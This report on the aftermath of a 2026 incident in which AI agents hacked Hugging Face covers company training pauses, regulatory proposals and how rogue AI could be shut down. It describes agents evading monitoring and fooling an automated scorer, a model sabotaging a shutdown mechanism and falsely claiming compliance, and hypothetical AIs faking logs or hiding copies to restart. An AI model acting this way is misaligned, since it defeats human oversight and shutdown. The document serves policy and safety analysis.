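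In October, METR reported that outside researchers had also found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the monitoring as it stood on July 21.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic revealed around day 42 that, after its own incidents, it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan reports that the company also built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

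Some of this began before OpenAI's July disclosure. Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old jobs. It also says of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

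In a longer delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

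Six weeks is short compared with the recent acceleration. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, the company made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly 23 months at its old pace. Even if all its work had stopped for six weeks, it would have lost less than three of those months, and most of the work continued.

### What the employees asked for

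On day 7, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

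They wanted the option of slowing down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They said the world lacks that option because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down first. The statement came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure but doesn't mention the break-in.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signature list on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours.

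John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm would do this, and the statement is a very clear case of insiders telling each other that it is acceptable to act. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, apparently because they still saw some downside to being named.

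OpenAI had begun stopping work before the statement was published, so the statement did not prompt OpenAI's pause, although some people in the industry credited it with the training pauses. It may have helped to prolong the pauses or to bring about Anthropic's.

Investors complained that a slowdown would let the winners capture their regulators or would threaten open-source AI, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

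### How much time does a 14-day wait buy?

On day 53, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was the break-in, which Amodei said every leading company should treat as if it had happened to them. Amodei thought an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

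Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models show the relevant faults, so he thinks even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Companies can't complete the second step by themselves, because some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally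 difficult without government support.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that limits how fast it develops AI can also loosen that limit.

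On day 132, Amodei said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed this kind of waiting period as one of five principles for legislation, but suggested that the legal minimum start at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. If it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, a 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for the new one.

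A 14-day wait is also short compared with the roughly 54 days OpenAI needed to interpret the signals it had in late May. If a fault in a new Claude model took as long to recognize, Anthropic would have been using the model to improve its successors for almost six weeks before anyone noticed. A 60-day wait would have been just long enough to find the fault first.

Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and Anthropic may lengthen it. The shorter period probably reflects how long a company thinks it can wait while its rivals do nothing similar, which is the problem the employees had described in July.

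### What did Washington do?

Some American politicians reacted early. On day 14, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*). By day 29, Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening Senate action, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. On day 44, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that the agents' behavior "should serve as a warning shot to us all" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)).

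President Donald Trump was harder to persuade. On day 55, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On day 70, he and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

The accord describes four layers of checks for companies that build frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

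1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and has problems fixed.

The list is sensible, and its first item plainly responds to the summer's incidents. An outside auditor might well have asked in June why OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover its hacking tests. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, and Amodei called it only "a start".

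OpenAI's behavior that day shows how little the accord required. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the company launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman postponed selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. During Altman's keynote, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the agents began hacking outsiders.

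Trump's later statements were mixed. On day 75, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On day 121, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

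The newsletter Transformer reported that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by day 136, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
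| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than any of these and ban superintelligence.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the employees wanted, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress had passed it on December 4, they would have taken effect in June 2028. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, the government would gain the power to limit the pace of AI development only after the period when it was most needed.

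Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability alone isn't enough because the incentives aren't aligned.

California used existing law instead of waiting for Congress. On day 118 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can change how companies behave before a judge rules, because other developers now have to consider how they would explain their own tests in court, but it is still a slow way to stop an AI system.

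### Europe and China

The European Commission could act under an existing law, the EU's AI Act. From August 2 (day 12), the act let it evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies behind them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On day 136, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

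So a regulator with the power to act took more than four months to get close to opening a case. Part of the difficulty may be legal. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which could mean it doesn't cover a company's internal tests, such as the one in which the agents did their damage in July.

China at first reacted publicly with suspicion to the American companies' calls for a slowdown. In mid-September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling them a "Cold War tactic". But that month the White House took steps with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. On day 105, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems' whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

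In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to any action, but it weakens the argument that the United States can't slow down because China doesn't take the danger seriously.

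### Was this a fast response or business as usual?

The table sorts the main responses by what they had achieved by December 4.

| Who | Stopped or delayed | Added safeguards | Spoke, proposed or began a process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work with the main model's family, some Astra training, its largest training run | Wider monitoring, automatic pauses | Promised access for outside evaluators |
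| Anthropic | Hacking tests, some training, the next pretraining run | Blocking tool, outside evaluators, 14-day wait | Proposed principles for legislation |
| US federal government | Nothing | Voluntary accord | Task force, proposals in Congress |
| California | Nothing | Nothing new | Lawsuit |
| European Commission | Nothing | Nothing new | Questions, planned investigations |
| China | Nothing | Nothing new | Promised faster legislation and standards |

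One reading is that the political response was unusually fast. Within two months of the break-in, the heads of rival companies had publicly agreed that AI should slow down, even though it injured nobody and did little economic damage. Trump went from "hoax" to accepting guardrails in about seven weeks. Four and a half months without a new law isn't slow either, since Congress took about nine months to pass the drug law after the elixir deaths of 1937.

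On the other reading, frontier development continued almost unchanged. OpenAI finished Astra and was selling a better version by November. Anthropic went public the same month, while METR was reporting that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Each halt was voluntary, and the company that had called it could end it at any time.

The second reading describes what companies built, while the first mainly describes what people said. So far, the only new restraints on training are ones the companies chose themselves, though what people said could still matter a great deal if it leads to rules. It is also unclear how much of the political shift came from the incident, because AI research was visibly accelerating in the same months and the employees' statement was entirely about that acceleration.

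Amodei's warning about a botnet gives a rough sense of whether the response was fast enough. His shorter estimate, six months from the September essay, ends on March 12, 2027, or day 234. By December 4, day 136, governments had not produced a binding rule. They had 98 days left if the shorter estimate is right, and until September 2027 if the longer one is.

Companies and governments could respond very differently to a worse incident, so the months since July are only weak evidence of what they would do. More fear would make drastic action easier to defend. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly halted tests and training, which no customer depended on that day. It would be much harder to switch off a misbehaving model that hospitals and banks were using. Lawmakers would be better prepared than they were in July, because several bills are already written.

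## How quickly could AI systems be shut down?

Once people believe that an AI is dangerous, somebody still has to order a shutdown and carry it out. How long this takes depends mostly on where the AI is running. A developer can stop a test on its own machines within hours or days. A model that hospitals or armies rely on would be harder to withdraw, because stopping it would also do harm. Copies on other people's machines might keep running despite a shutdown order.

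### On the developer's own machines

A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to stop a model that only its own staff use. It has to end the running jobs, cancel the agents' passwords and access keys, and find every saved copy that someone might start again. The developer loses research time and may have to delay a product.

The best evidence on timing comes from July, when OpenAI began stopping its agents within hours but took ten days to shut down the last version it found running. An up-to-date list of every running copy might therefore save more time than a faster way to shut copies down.

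Outsiders would have trouble forcing a company to act. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required this, according to a California Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 53.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why the people closest to an AI might fail to stop it. They may be unwilling to, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. The AI may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against the company, or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. A capable, hostile AI would try to bring about all four at once, for instance by faking logs and deceiving the staff who could order a shutdown.

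### In services that people depend on

When other organizations have built a model into their services, several parties can shut it down, but most can stop only some of its use. A hospital can stop using the model, a cloud company can disconnect the machines it runs on, and the developer can block one customer or all of them.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that a shutdown can range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data center. Broader shutdowns tend to do more collateral damage. Before giving an order, an official would need to know where the trouble is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. Someone would also have to check that the intervention had worked.

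A developer can't always shut down an AI system built on its model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, trains it further for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The license limits what the firm can build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent. A developer might have just as little control over a model that an army ran on its own computers.

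McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations need a plan for it. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long it takes to withdraw a model from a hospital or a bank. Blocking access might take minutes, but finding staff or another system to do the model's work could take far longer, and officials might delay the shutdown until a replacement was ready.

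Preparation can also help officials decide faster. Suppose they think a model might cause a $100 billion disaster, and that a shutdown would certainly prevent it but cost $10 billion. On these figures alone, they should shut the model down if they put the chance of disaster above 10 percent. If hospitals and banks had backup arrangements that cut the cost of a shutdown to $1 billion, that threshold would fall to 1 percent. Officials would need much less evidence, so they could give the order sooner. Growing dependence on AI has the opposite effect because it raises the cost of a shutdown.

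A government might also doubt that its own switch would achieve much. In September 2026 the UK government rejected proposals for an emergency switch, arguing that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if the same systems stayed available or were developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That argument is good for an AI attacking Britain from abroad but weaker for a misbehaving model inside a British hospital, because the hospital would still need a safe way to stop using it.

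### On other people's machines

Once copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control, shutting them down requires help from people who may never have heard of the AI. Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses in order, with the least precise and most costly last.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
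| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running elsewhere |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
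| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses machines abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut power to a data center both quickly and legally. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials might also struggle to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a rogue copy could run at many sites too small to have trained it.

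In an obvious national emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The law would matter most in a less extreme case, such as an agent that spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organizations while sending its operator false logs. That would justify a shutdown, but officials might not be willing to break the law to order one.

No one has measured how long this kind of shutdown would take either, but a made-up example shows how a short delay could make it impossible. Suppose a rogue AI has 100 copies, the number grows by 10 percent a day, and the authorities can find and stop 20 copies a day. If they start at once, they stop every copy in eight days. If they start a week later, they face 195 copies and need 39 days. If they wait one more day, they face 214 copies, which add about 21 a day. That is more than the authorities can stop, so they never catch up.

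The faster an AI can copy itself, the harder it would be to shut down. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move to new machines before people detect it and order a shutdown.

Several pending bills would create AI kill switches, but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who decides to shut a system down and too little on how anyone would do it.

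### Vulnerable before anything goes wrong

A country can lose its easier ways of stopping an AI before any AI misbehaves. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) calls this a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers one.

People can create this condition themselves, for example by giving an AI wide permissions in a power grid because their competitors have done so. An AI could also contribute by getting around its limits and acquiring resources that nobody meant it to have. The trigger could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, an error unrelated to the AI's aims. In one harmless malfunction, early GPT models asked about a rare string of letters explained the word "distribute" instead.

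A society vulnerable to a misaligned AI may see no harm for a long time. Safeguards may be holding the AI back, or it may still be gathering resources, and people may not know which. Each new task or increase in access changes the risk and makes earlier experience a less reliable guide.

Stix and colleagues argue that a society in this condition will very probably suffer a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. But that could take a long time. A constant annual risk of 1 percent adds up to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. If people learned from experience and halved the risk every year, the total would never reach 2 percent. The argument is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't establish how soon the preparations will be needed.

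The playbook also sorts losses of control into three degrees, based on how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can still do it.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

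The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a US government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance and adjusted it for inflation. They needed a common measure because the literature is vague. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios they found in 130 works, only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage.

By this measure, the July break-in was almost certainly a deviation. But the playbook uses the same dollar estimate for how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, and these can differ. A hidden rogue deployment might be nearly impossible to remove even though it had done no damage yet. Someone who judged it by the damage would call it mild when stopping it mattered most.

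To avoid vulnerability, Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the access and permissions it needs for its task, with particular care in critical infrastructure, military work and AI research. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to erode these limits over time, so they also want emergency plans that people can carry out easily.

### Accidents and adversaries

The contents of such a plan should depend on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental from adversarial cases. In an accidental case, people lose control because they depend too heavily on AI, or because many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally undermines human control.

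Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic controls that people install in advance and can reset quickly, such as the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. An adversary would adapt to circuit breakers, so Gruetzemacher instead recommends escalation, in which officials authorize increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

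The proposal divides both kinds of response into three classes. The more severe the measures, the higher the authority that should approve them.

| Class | Scale of the response | For an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Automatic off switches, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation, AI tools used against the system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on data centers, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
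| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A Class 2 response could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care and supplies of food and water. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves it for the most extreme threats and generally advises against automating it, because a false alarm would then cause a catastrophe.

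An AI that has been contained may also start again if officials restore the networks before eliminating it. For example, it could hide pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when the restrictions ease. The best time to act is therefore the short period after an AI has begun to operate independently but before it has backup machines, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this the self-exfiltration window.

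The scheme's weak point is that people may not know which kind of case they face. In July, OpenAI's agents deliberately attacked another company, but they weren't trying to escape human control and didn't resist when Hugging Face cut them off. Staff who saw only the first alert couldn't have known this. The safest response would be for a circuit breaker to stop the agents at once and for staff to treat them as adversaries until an investigation shows otherwise.

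Gruetzemacher wants a damaged or compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the AI by default. This is easy to accept for a test cluster but could be dangerous in a hospital unless staff could take over from the AI. The proposal also leaves out detection and verification, and in OpenAI's case most of the delay came before anyone decided to act.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) assesses three ways to counter an AI that has already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI that would hunt or hinder the rogue one. Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that countries need to coordinate their plans before a crisis, and that preventing such a situation is far more important.

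Governments can at least rehearse their response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the National Security Council committee that would have to recommend a response. A rehearsal won't make an internet shutdown more feasible, but it lets officials find out in advance who else they would need to involve.

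### Can people agree on the signs in advance?

People could decide on a shutdown faster if they had already agreed which signs justify one. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scheme based on how intelligence agencies watch for threats. Under it, analysts would list worrying behaviors in advance, then record when somebody observes one.

The institute lists seven behaviors: scheming, deception, manipulating people, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, skillfully pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and drifting from intended behavior. It grades the evidence from 0 to 5.

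| Level | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviors has appeared anywhere |
| 1 | They have appeared only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | There are isolated cases in real use, or several studies point to the same behavior |
| 3 | Cases in real use form a pattern, or one system shows two or more of the behaviors |
| 4 | Cases are widespread, one case combines three or more behaviors, or there is deliberate concealment or measurable harm |
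| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and the harm is large |

The research group Palisade tested whether models would let someone shut them down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. This resistance to shutdown belongs at Level 1 because it happened only in a controlled test. If one customer's agent did the same at work, that would be Level 2, and a pattern across many customers would be Level 3.

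But some of the models Palisade tested also falsely claimed to have complied, which is deception. Two behaviors in one system can justify Level 3, so two careful analysts could grade the same experiment two levels apart. The break-in at Hugging Face is equally hard to classify, because it began in a test but harmed a real company.

The most important line is between Levels 3 and 4. In an Institute for Security and Technology interview, one of the scheme's designers said that people can still intervene and correct the problem at Level 3, but may be losing that ability at Level 4. The institute also warns that a Level 4 system may already be widely used and may act faster than people can respond. An agreement meant to leave time for a shutdown should therefore require action by Level 3.

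California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

These deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. If a company took 54 days to understand what it had seen, as OpenAI did, it could arguably report the incident 69 days after first seeing it and still be on time.

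The definition is also narrow, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception significantly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in injured nobody, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report it.

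SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Better algorithms could allow a dangerous model to be trained with fewer.

Even a prompt report won't necessarily lead to a shutdown. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, though the state must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting January 1, 2027.

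A more basic objection is that companies will change any threshold they have set when keeping to it becomes expensive. Anthropic may have had good reasons for changing its threshold for automated AI research, but when a company controls its own threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made a change to fix a mistake or to avoid having to stop.

A written threshold can make changes to it visible. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare the two versions. But the company can publish its reasons after making the change, and nobody has the power to reject them. A stronger rule would let a company tighten a threshold immediately but make it wait 30 days before loosening one, so that outsiders could object while the old threshold still applied.
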